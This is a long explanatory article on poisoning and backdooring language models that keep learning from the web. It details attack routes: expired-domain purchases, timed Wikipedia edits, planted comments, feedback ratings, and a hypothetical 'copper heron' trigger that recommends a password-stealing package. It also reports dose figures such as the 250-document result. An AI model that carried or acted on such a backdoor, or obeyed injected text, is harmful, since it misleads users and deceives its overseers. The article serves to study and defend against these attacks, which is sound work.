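# Data poisoning and Trojans in AI systems that keep learning from the open web: attack, detection and recovery

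## What does it mean to poison a system that keeps learning from the web?

Data poisoning means adding content to the data a machine-learning system learns from to make the system behave as an attacker wants. The change may be a general bias, such as a habit of praising one company's products. It may also be a backdoor, which many researchers call a Trojan, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen word, image or topic appears. Security researchers were already studying poisoning in the 2000s, when the usual target was a spam filter. It matters for language models because their developers gather much of the training text from public web pages written by strangers, and keep collecting more.

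### How a model learns, and goes on learning

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model completes it almost at random. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the word that actually followed becomes a little more likely, and after millions of sentences the completions make sense.

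OpenAI adds that the model keeps no copies of the sentences. That is slightly too strong as a general claim, because *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, lists the extraction of training data among the known attacks. Still, a bad web page leaves small changes across a great many weights, with no single entry for that page that an operator could find and delete.

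Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the developer trains the model on general text in bulk. Fine-tuning follows, using a smaller and more selective set of data, such as answers people have written for the model to imitate, or people's judgements of which of several answers is best. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. A deployed model is one of these checkpoints, and a developer who has kept earlier ones can return to them.

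Programs select the text used for pretraining, and nobody reads it before the model trains on it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider it infeasible to check web-scale data by hand, and they cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion weights should train on 11 trillion tokens.

A developer who wants to keep a model current therefore repeats a cycle. First, a program called a crawler visits web addresses and saves what it finds. OpenAI runs one named GPTBot, which site owners can turn away with a standard control file, robots.txt. Developers can also start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that regularly releases new snapshots. A curation pipeline then extracts the text, filters it and removes duplicates. OpenAI says it filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information.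 Next, the developer trains the model, tests it on data held out from training, and deploys it. By the next crawl, some pages have changed owners or content, new ones have appeared, and the deployed model may have written some of the new text.

"Keeps learning" can mean several things. In periodic retraining, the developer trains a new model from scratch on a newer crawl. In continual pretraining, the developer keeps training the existing weights on fresh general text. Continual learning is the broad term for updating weights repeatedly. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2025) explains that a network trained on one task after another tends to lose what it learned earlier, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. Some remedies penalise large changes to the weights that mattered for older tasks, while others replay old data, real or synthetic,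 alongside the new.

A developer can also train on user feedback: ratings, accepted or rejected suggestions, and whole conversations. Finally, a system can consult content stored in a search index or an agent's memory without changing its weights. Anything added to the store can affect the next answer that draws on it.

### Which deployed systems really do this

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI retains some of the data and takes steps to reduce the personal information in it before training. This account does not support the popular picture of a chatbot's weights shifting while people talk to it. There is a gap between a conversation with ChatGPT and any change in its weights, though OpenAI does not say how long.

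According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, this use of conversations is on by default for the personal Free, Plus and Pro plans. It is off by default for the business products and the API. OpenAI describes separate controls for memory in its guide to consumer data. A remark in one chat can therefore change a later answer to the same user through memory, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI does not specify in these documents whether a new model starts from its predecessor's weights or from scratch, so they don't establish how much ChatGPT relies on periodic retraining and how much on continual pretraining.

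Cursor, the maker of a code editor, comes much closer to live learning. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor reports more than 400 million requests a day to this model and trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject. When Cursor described the process, rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. In March 2026 it described a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent, with a new checkpoint every five hours. The weights still change only from one checkpoint to the next. Because the training data comes from what users do, an outsider can influence it directly by using an account but not by publishing a web page.

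### Backdoor, trigger, payload

Suppose a company offers a coding assistant called Pell and retrains it every three months on crawled web pages. An attacker wants programmers to install tallybrook, a software package that secretly copies their passwords. The attacker publishes tutorials and forum answers in which the unusual phrase "copper heron" always appears shortly before advice to install tallybrook. After the next round of training, Pell recommends tallybrook when a question contains "copper heron", but answers ordinary questions as well as before.

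The phrase "copper heron" is the trigger, and the recommendation of tallybrook is the payload, which is what the backdoored system does when the trigger appears. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the system does what the attacker wants. If a tester asks Pell 200 questions containing "copper heron" and 170 of the answers recommend tallybrook, the rate is 170/200, or 85%. The tester should also ask the same questions without the phrase. If Pell still recommends tallybrook in 160 of the answers, it has a general bias towards tallybrook and the phrase has very little effect.

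*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) states the idea more formally. Let P(x) equal 1 when an input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants a model that meets two conditions. First, its accuracy on clean test data must reach the threshold set by the model's user, who would otherwise reject it. Second, on every input with P(x) = 1, its output must differ from an honestly trained model's, either in a way the attacker has chosen or simply by being wrong. Ordinary testing fails to detect the attack because a test set without the trigger measures only how well the model meets the first condition.

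An attacker has to plan how the trigger will reach the model. If the trigger is a rare phrase, the attacker must put it in front of the model, perhaps in a comment inside a file that a programmer opens. If the trigger is a topic, such as any question about bookkeeping software, ordinary users will set off the backdoor without knowing it, but the developer's testers may too. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a capable attacker could avoid discovery in testing with a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, one of which does not occur in the developer's laboratory.

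Banerjee and Aarne consider general bias the least worrying form of such tampering, since evaluators can uncover it by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive subjects. But evaluators have to think of a subject before they can test it, so a small untriggered preference for one bookkeeping package could last a long time. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that removing a bias is harder than finding it, because developers can rarely trace it to particular training examples.

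Researchers define "data poisoning" differently. Guo and colleagues use the term only for attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, and treat backdoors as separate. Vassilev and colleagues count backdoor poisoning as one form of data poisoning. The wider definition suits the open web better because an outside attacker publishes pages in both cases, and the attacks differ only in what the model learns from those pages.

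### Two things a backdoor is easily confused with

In older computer security, a Trojan horse is a program that looks useful but carries hidden instructions, which the computer carries out when somebody runs it. The package tallybrook is a Trojan horse in this sense. The backdoor in Pell's weights, however, contains no instructions. It only makes certain words more probable when the trigger appears, so a virus scanner that looks for known malicious code has nothing to match. Banerjee and Aarne draw the same contrast between poisoned training and a change to a program's code, which security tools can flag. The backdoor causes harm only when someone or something acts on the model's output, such as a programmer who installs the package or agent software that executes the model's commands without asking.

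Prompt injection is text that misleads a system only while the system is reading it. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to a design weakness in language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in the data. Suppose Pell opens a web page while answering a question, and a line on the page tells AI assistants to recommend tallybrook. Pell may follow this instruction for that one answer, but the line doesn't change its weights, so answers that draw on other pages are unaffected.

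The same page can act as an injection today and as training text when the next crawl picks it up. Stored content falls between these two cases. If Pell writes the page's advice into its memory, the effect continues after Pell has read the page, even though the weights remain clean. Attacks on agents' memories exploit this.

### From spam filters to stop signs

The problem of a system that learns from its enemies' material was well understood before deep learning. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains it regularly, for example every week, on the email its members receive, in order to keep up with changes in spam. SpamBayes gives each word a score. Leaving out a smoothing step, the score of a word w is

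score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

where s(w) is the share of spam emails that contain w and h(w) the share of legitimate emails that do.

In a made-up example, the word "meeting" occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 5 of 5,000 spam emails, which gives it a score of 0.09, a sign of legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 101 emails, each containing an entire English dictionary, and the organisation correctly labels them as spam. "Meeting" now occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.68. The scores of other ordinary words rise too, and at the next retraining the filter starts to hold back legitimate mail. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, 101 such emails, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, made the filter useless to most users.

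The 1% figure makes the attack seem to need less poisoned data than it did, because it counts messages rather than text. Nelson and colleagues note that at 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained six to seven times as many tokens as the whole original dataset. Anyone comparing poisoning results should check whether a percentage counts documents or text.

They also tried a narrower attack on one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam full of words that the bid will probably contain. When they added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000, with only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets. Such an attacker is largely unconcerned with the rest of the mail, so the method is close to a backdoor with a topic as its trigger.

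Microsoft's Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, made the general problem famous in March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Microsoft advertised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Users soon got Tay to write offensive tweets, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised two days after the launch. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users who exploited a vulnerability.

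Tay is weaker evidence about poisoning than its fame suggests, because Lee's explanation leaves unclear whether Tay's weights changed during those hours or it merely reused what people had just typed. Hostile users did, however, organise within a day.

In 2017 Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers, starting with one that recognised handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, put a small bright mark in the corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on both the originals and the copies. The network then mislabelled more than 99% of the digits that carried the mark, as intended. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the altered copies.

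Their better-known experiment used photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. They trained one network for each of three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned network. Gu and colleagues call this comparable, which is true of the averages, but in the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who tested each type of sign might have noticed the drop. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and a poisoned network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

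The last experiment in *BadNets* looks briefly at how later training affects a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the backdoored American network on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was then 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that started out clean. Some of the damage therefore carried over. This was a mild test, however, because the retraining replaced only the network's final layers and kept the earlier ones, which contain the neurons that respond to the trigger.

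### What an outside web author can and cannot do

The attacker in *BadNets* trains the network for the customer and so controls almost everything about it. They can add any images with any labels, change settings such as the learning rate, or set the weights by hand, as long as the finished network has the structure the customer ordered and passes the customer's tests. Someone who only writes web pages has far less control. Their position resembles the one Nelson and colleagues assumed, in which the attacker writes the body of an email but not its header, and the victim always files the email as spam.

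For the web, Carlini and colleagues assume a relatively unskilled attacker with little money who can change what a small number of web addresses serve. They also assume that everyone who assembles or downloads the dataset is honest. If the dataset's maker has published the list of addresses it covers, the attacker knows them, but has no other inside knowledge. The attacker cannot add or remove addresses, or change the labels or captions stored with the list.

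That last restriction matters for collections of captioned images, where an outsider can swap the picture but not its caption. It hardly matters for text, because in pretraining the model learns to predict each word of a page from the words before it, so whoever writes the page controls both the input and the label. Pell's attacker can put "copper heron" and tallybrook in the same paragraph without needing anyone else to label it.

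Banerjee and Aarne call outside poisoning of pretraining data a "spray and pray" operation because, after publishing the pages, the attacker cannot determine whether they survive the filters, whether the developer selects them, or whether they influence the model as intended. An insider can study the filters and write text that passes them. Insiders can also reach the fine-tuning data, most of which comes from private sources. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less rigorously than web text, but they give no measurements to support that judgement.

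Poisoning fine-tuning data generally requires inside access, but user feedback is an exception. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that outsiders with ordinary accounts could repeatedly coax a model into bad answers and give those answers a thumbs-up, until the developer's training teaches the model to prefer them. They cite no experiment on this attack. Its success would depend on how the developer weighs and cleans the feedback, and on how many honest users give feedback on the same subject.

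In Vassilev and colleagues' terms, a web author has "training data control" over a small part of the data. If the system reads web pages while it answers, the author also has "resource control", which prompt injection requires. "Model control", the power to change the weights directly, is limited to insiders, suppliers of ready-made models and anyone a developer lets fine-tune the model.

A small number of documents may be enough to poison a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents backdoored models of up to 13 billion weights. But a laboratory can put its documents straight into the training set. Carlini and colleagues object that a vast literature on poisoning assumes this access without addressing how an attacker would get it. An attacker who publishes a web page must first get the page collected, and then get it past the curation pipeline.

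## How does planted content get from a web page into the training data?

A planted text has to be on the page at the moment of collection. Carlini and colleagues found two cases in which an outsider can arrange this with some confidence: image datasets that exist only as lists of web addresses, and the snapshots of its content that Wikipedia publishes on a fixed schedule. Most text for language models comes instead from crawls of ordinary websites, where an outsider has to rely on chance. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that chance for text posted in comment sections.

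### Buying an address that is already on the list

Makers of large image datasets often publish only the images' web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with captions, and users must download the images from the original sites. Storage costs, privacy and copyright are all reasons to publish datasets this way. The list stays fixed after publication, but the owner of a listed address can change what it serves, so someone who downloads the dataset may receive different content from what its maker saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference "split-view poisoning".

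The simplest way to control a listed address is to buy its domain name. Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and serve new pictures at all of the old addresses. The attacker doesn't need to know when a victim will download the dataset, because every later download will fetch the new pictures.

Carlini and colleagues searched ten datasets for expired domains, checked which were for sale, and ranked those by the number of images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, a similar dataset. Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could already have taken over 0.1% of its images.

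Such an attack affects only people who download the pictures after the purchase. To see whether anyone still did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned only error messages, and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and made few unrelated requests. Over six months, they still counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned.

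The attacker cannot edit the captions but can choose which captioned images to replace. In a simulated attack, Carlini and colleagues picked 1,000 images in LAION-400M whose captions contained a word such as "apple" and whose domains were for sale. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated picture. They did the same for nine other words, each with its own picture, and trained an image-recognition model on the altered dataset. The model gave the picture the attacker's label 60% of the time, although each word required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset. In a second test, they used captions marked as unsafe and got a filter for sexual images to reject 90% of the harmless pictures they had chosen.

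They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none in LAION-400M. In CC3M, a smaller dataset, one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, but the new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where a standard protection is missing, a check that the downloaded file matches the original. Carlini and colleagues replied that the makers of nearly every large dataset of the past decade had left it out. Six of the datasets have since added such checks, which limits the attack. Changing a web page after Common Crawl has taken a snapshot also doesn't alter that snapshot, because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves.

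### Editing Wikipedia just before it is copied

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies, which for the English edition come out on the 1st and 20th of each month. An attacker can edit almost any article, but volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the copying program reaches the article. But if the program copies the article before volunteers undo the edit, the false text stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues call an attack timed this way frontrunning poisoning.

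The attacker therefore has to predict when the program will reach a particular article. A full run takes nearly a day, but the program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. This gives a simple estimate:

time of copying ≈ start of this run + (time of copying in the last run − start of the last run)

Suppose the last run started at midnight and reached the article on bookkeeping software at 7:10. If the next run starts at 2:00, the attacker should expect it to reach that article at about 9:10. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the start times but not when the program copied each article. An attacker can work this out from the public record of edits, because the program must have copied the article after the last edit that appears in the copy and before the first one that doesn't. Edits to neighbouring articles in the sequence narrow the interval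 further. Most of the resulting predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes.

An edit made too early may disappear before the program arrives, and an edit made too late misses the run altogether. For each possible lead time, Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of edits that would get through as the average, over all articles, of

(1 if the edit comes before the copying, otherwise 0) × (1 − probability that someone has undone it by then)

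The second factor comes from 18 months of real edits, in which about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. With the best lead time, 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English copy. The estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Of these editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mostly because they are smaller and the copying program's timing is more regular.

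Carlini and colleagues estimated timing conservatively, assuming the worst case for the attacker whenever the exact moment of copying was uncertain. Their figures are less conservative about Wikipedia's defences. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would stop anyone from attacking the whole encyclopedia. It is safer to read 6.5% as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets through than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could corrupt.

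### Posting on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only a small part of a modern training set. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection from the Allen Institute for AI, and most of the rest comes from Common Crawl. They therefore asked what an attacker could achieve by writing comments on ordinary websites. They took the idea from propaganda campaigns in which one operator runs many automated accounts, but here the comments are meant for crawlers to collect. The attacker has no inside knowledge but can run the same published filtering tools that developers use.

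Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It estimates the probability that a planted text ends up in the training set by multiplying three others:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is injectable if an outsider can put text on it. The text is captured if it remains after a program converts the crawled page to plain text. It is not filtered if the page then passes every step of the curation pipeline. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability covers only the pages that met the earlier conditions.

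For the first term, Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They simulated the attack by replacing real comments in the stored pages with invented questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The text extractor kept 71.9% of these. Finally, they ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. Simple rules removed pages that were too short, too repetitive, full of symbols or on a list of blocked addresses. A language filter kept pages that contained at least two very common English words and that a classifier rated as more than 65% likely to be English. A quality classifier then scored each page against a threshold for its topic. The table applies the measured rates to a million crawled pages.

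| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 0.055, or 5.5%, and the full calculation is

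0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, but the measured rates support the lower figure.

To get n documents into the training set, an attacker has to try n/p pages, where p is the probability of inclusion. For 250 documents, the number that was enough for a backdoor in one experiment, this comes to 250/0.0013, or about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, and a program can skip them at once, so the attacker has to post only 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments.

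Many comment sections, though, require an account. In a separate count of commenting software, Graf and colleagues found forms open to anyone on 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, about 23%. That count covers more pages than the sample described in the main text, and they do not explain the discrepancy. If only pages with open forms count as injectable, the probability of inclusion falls to roughly 0.03%, and the attacker has to search about 820,000 pages to find places to post the same 6,300 comments. That would still be feasible for an automated campaign.

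Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. The comparison exaggerates the attacker's reach because it requires a planted comment on every crawled page that has a comment section, and it counts a page with a 37-word planted comment as equal to a whole encyclopedia article.

### Why the filters miss a false comment

The filters work on whole pages, so a comment is more likely to pass if it appears under a well-written article. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. None of the filters checks whether a statement is true. One page scored far above the quality threshold even though it carried a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

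The wording of a planted comment seems to make little difference to whether it survives filtering. Graf and colleagues had a language model write comments with false claims, told it which ones had survived, and let it try again over several rounds, but the survival rate did not improve significantly. If survival depends mostly on the rest of the page, an attacker would gain more by choosing pages carefully than by rewording comments. Posting only on English pages, for instance, would avoid most of the losses at the language filter. Graf and colleagues did not test how much choosing pages would help, so a careful attacker's success rate may be well above their estimate.

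Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, because this could have harmed the sites and their users. Instead, they used three different tools to post automatically to their own copy of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the comment sections they found. All three tools worked, but the copy had default settings and no moderator. On a live site, a spam filter may block the comment, or the owner may delete it before the next crawl, and HalfLife as they applied it doesn't account for either. The filtering rates also come from a single open pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more or less strictly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports output from deliberate poisoning tools in real Common Crawl snapshots, so some planted text does get collected.

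### What happens to advertisements and rewritten pages

Online advertisements do not appear to reach training data through Common Crawl. They would otherwise seem an even easier route, because anyone with a budget can place text on thousands of sites without the owners approving each advertisement. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. In 92.9% of the slots, they found only an empty placeholder. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts, and the advertisement loads only after a script in the visitor's browser holds an auction for the space.

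Some crawlers do run them, so Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser. Most of the slots now filled, but about three quarters of them held a frame from another website, and browsers keep a frame's contents separate from the text of the page. A further 5.6% contained readable text, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, with nothing from advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles, which become part of a page's own text. An attacker could buy those, but would need each publisher's agreement.

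After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of planted text, with at least 250 pages for each. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages, while gibberish, which an attacker might plant to make a model answer with nonsense, survived in 1.2%.

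Graf and colleagues also planted harmful answers with a trigger, a meaningless string of four letters. The harmful content survived rewriting in 70.0% of the pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A backdoor needs both, so rewriting could turn an intended backdoor into a weaker general bias. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker who relied on such a trigger would have to try about 2.8 million pages instead of 190,000 to place 250 intact copies. A trigger made of ordinary words, like Pell's "copper heron", might survive more often, as might a topic, which a paraphrase has to preserve, but they tested neither.

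### Do planted comments change the model?

Planted text that reaches the training set helps the attacker only if the model learns from it. Graf and colleagues tested this with a general bias rather than a backdoor. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed these into web text from Dolma 3 and trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. The poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data to answer requests, a step called instruction tuning.

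To measure the bias, the researchers took questions they had kept out of the training data and compared two versions of each answer, identical except that the rivals' names were swapped. The score is how often the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version. An unbiased model would score about 50%. The table gives the results for the highest dose, averaged over the three pairs of rivals.

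| Weights | Clean, before tuning | Poisoned, before tuning | Clean, after tuning | Poisoned, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Before instruction tuning, models of every size showed a clear bias. Much smaller amounts of poisoned data also biased the largest model, which scored 63.7% when only 0.001% of its tokens were poisoned. Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. The two or three points that remain in the largest model could be noise, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of rivals.

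The format of the planted text also mattered. The scores in the table come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also tried plain text without labels, which looks much more like a real comment. It worked almost as well before tuning, but after tuning the two largest models showed practically no bias from it.

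The experiment also used far more documents than the small number that HalfLife makes look feasible. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, that is more than 10,000 comments in the finished training set. With an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to attempt comments on nearly 8 million pages. Graf and colleagues have shown that comments can reach a training set and that text of this kind can bias a model before tuning, but not that 190,000 attempts would leave a bias in a finished chatbot.

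### Getting in through the thumbs-up button

The thumbs-up attack that Banerjee and Aarne suggest needs no web page. *FDI* (2024) describes such an attack on systems that write code, and Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested one on a general language model. The attacker can't dictate the model's answers, so they ask it to flip a coin and, depending on the result, say either that a "wag" is an African animal or that no such species exists. They give a thumbs-up whenever the false answer appears. Hillel and colleagues simulated this on an open model with 7 billion weights, using 2,000 ratings, 10% of them from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions, the model went from choosing the false answer 5% of the time to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip request.

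When Hillel and colleagues simply asked what a wag was, the model went back to its original answer. Even with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the false claims appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers. Insecure code was much easier to plant. With the original 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the model's programs skipped a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen a model's existing habit than teach it a new fact. They used simulated ratings and openly available models, so the results do not show how well a commercial developer's checks on feedback would stop such a user.

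## How much poison does it take to plant a backdoor?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a simple backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Until recently, researchers usually stated the dose of a pretraining attack as a percentage. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for instance, reports backdoors in models of up to 7 billion weights, with 0.1% of the data poisoned for each attack. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage, large models would be safer, because developers train them on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens of poison.

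### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, who worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight set-ups, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They trained each combination with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

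Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. An attacker could use this to make a model useless whenever it reads certain web pages. Souly and colleagues chose this backdoor mostly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many others show up only after fine-tuning.

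Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens the model considers unlikely:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(token | the tokens before it))

Each model continued 300 unseen passages twice, once with the trigger appended and once without. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text was visibly degraded. For scale, a text in which every token had a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

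With 100 documents, the attack failed at all four model sizes. With 250, every model ended with a rise of more than 200, but the results were less uniform than the paper's title suggests. Anthropic's own summary of the study gives a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the other three. With 500 documents, the four sizes were hard to tell apart, with final rises between about 355 and 460.

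The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's data

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% of the 600-million-weight model's data

The share differs by a factor of about 22, yet the attack worked on both. (The recipe above would suggest documents of only about 800 tokens. Souly and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the models' tokenizer probably splits random fragments into more pieces.)

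Results during training are better evidence than the final scores. The two largest models began producing gibberish after training on somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, whether the full run contained 250 or 500. The smallest model began after about 150 to 250, and halving or doubling the amount of clean text did not change that number much.

### Changing the mixture, the timing and the order

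Seventy-two pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other factors by resuming training from published checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They also switched to a backdoor that changes the language of the model's output instead of making the output useless. After a trigger of three Latin-sounding words, the poisoned text continued in German for 300 tokens.

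The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5% across training runs. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though those with a lower share had seen much more clean text by then. Whether poison arrived at every training step, every second step or every fifth also made little difference.

The number of poisoned examples needed did depend on how densely they were packed into training. A training program processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. When poisoned examples filled half of a batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor than when they filled a tenth. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, but they did not test this directly. In the extreme case, all 1,024 examples in each batch were poisoned, and a high success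 rate took four batches, or about 4,100 examples. That test used a different backdoor, so the comparison with 250 documents is loose, but it shows that no single number holds for every way of delivering the poison. An attacker on the open web would normally benefit from this effect, because a few poisoned pages would be scattered through an enormous crawl.

For a system that keeps learning, a more worrying result is that four poisoned batches were enough to plant a backdoor in Pythia, whether they were introduced after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Training on more clean text beforehand did not make the model noticeably more resistant.

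When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate drifted down a little. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures and found no rule. In a run that began with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered the success rate by about the same amount. The backdoor also became more precise. Phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off at first but soon stopped doing so, which makes the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident.

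The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples with minimal effect on the success rate. The curve they fitted to these results is

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. To reach 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. This is what "near-constant" means here: the requirement grows with the dataset, but extremely slowly. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the curve should not be stretched far beyond the data.

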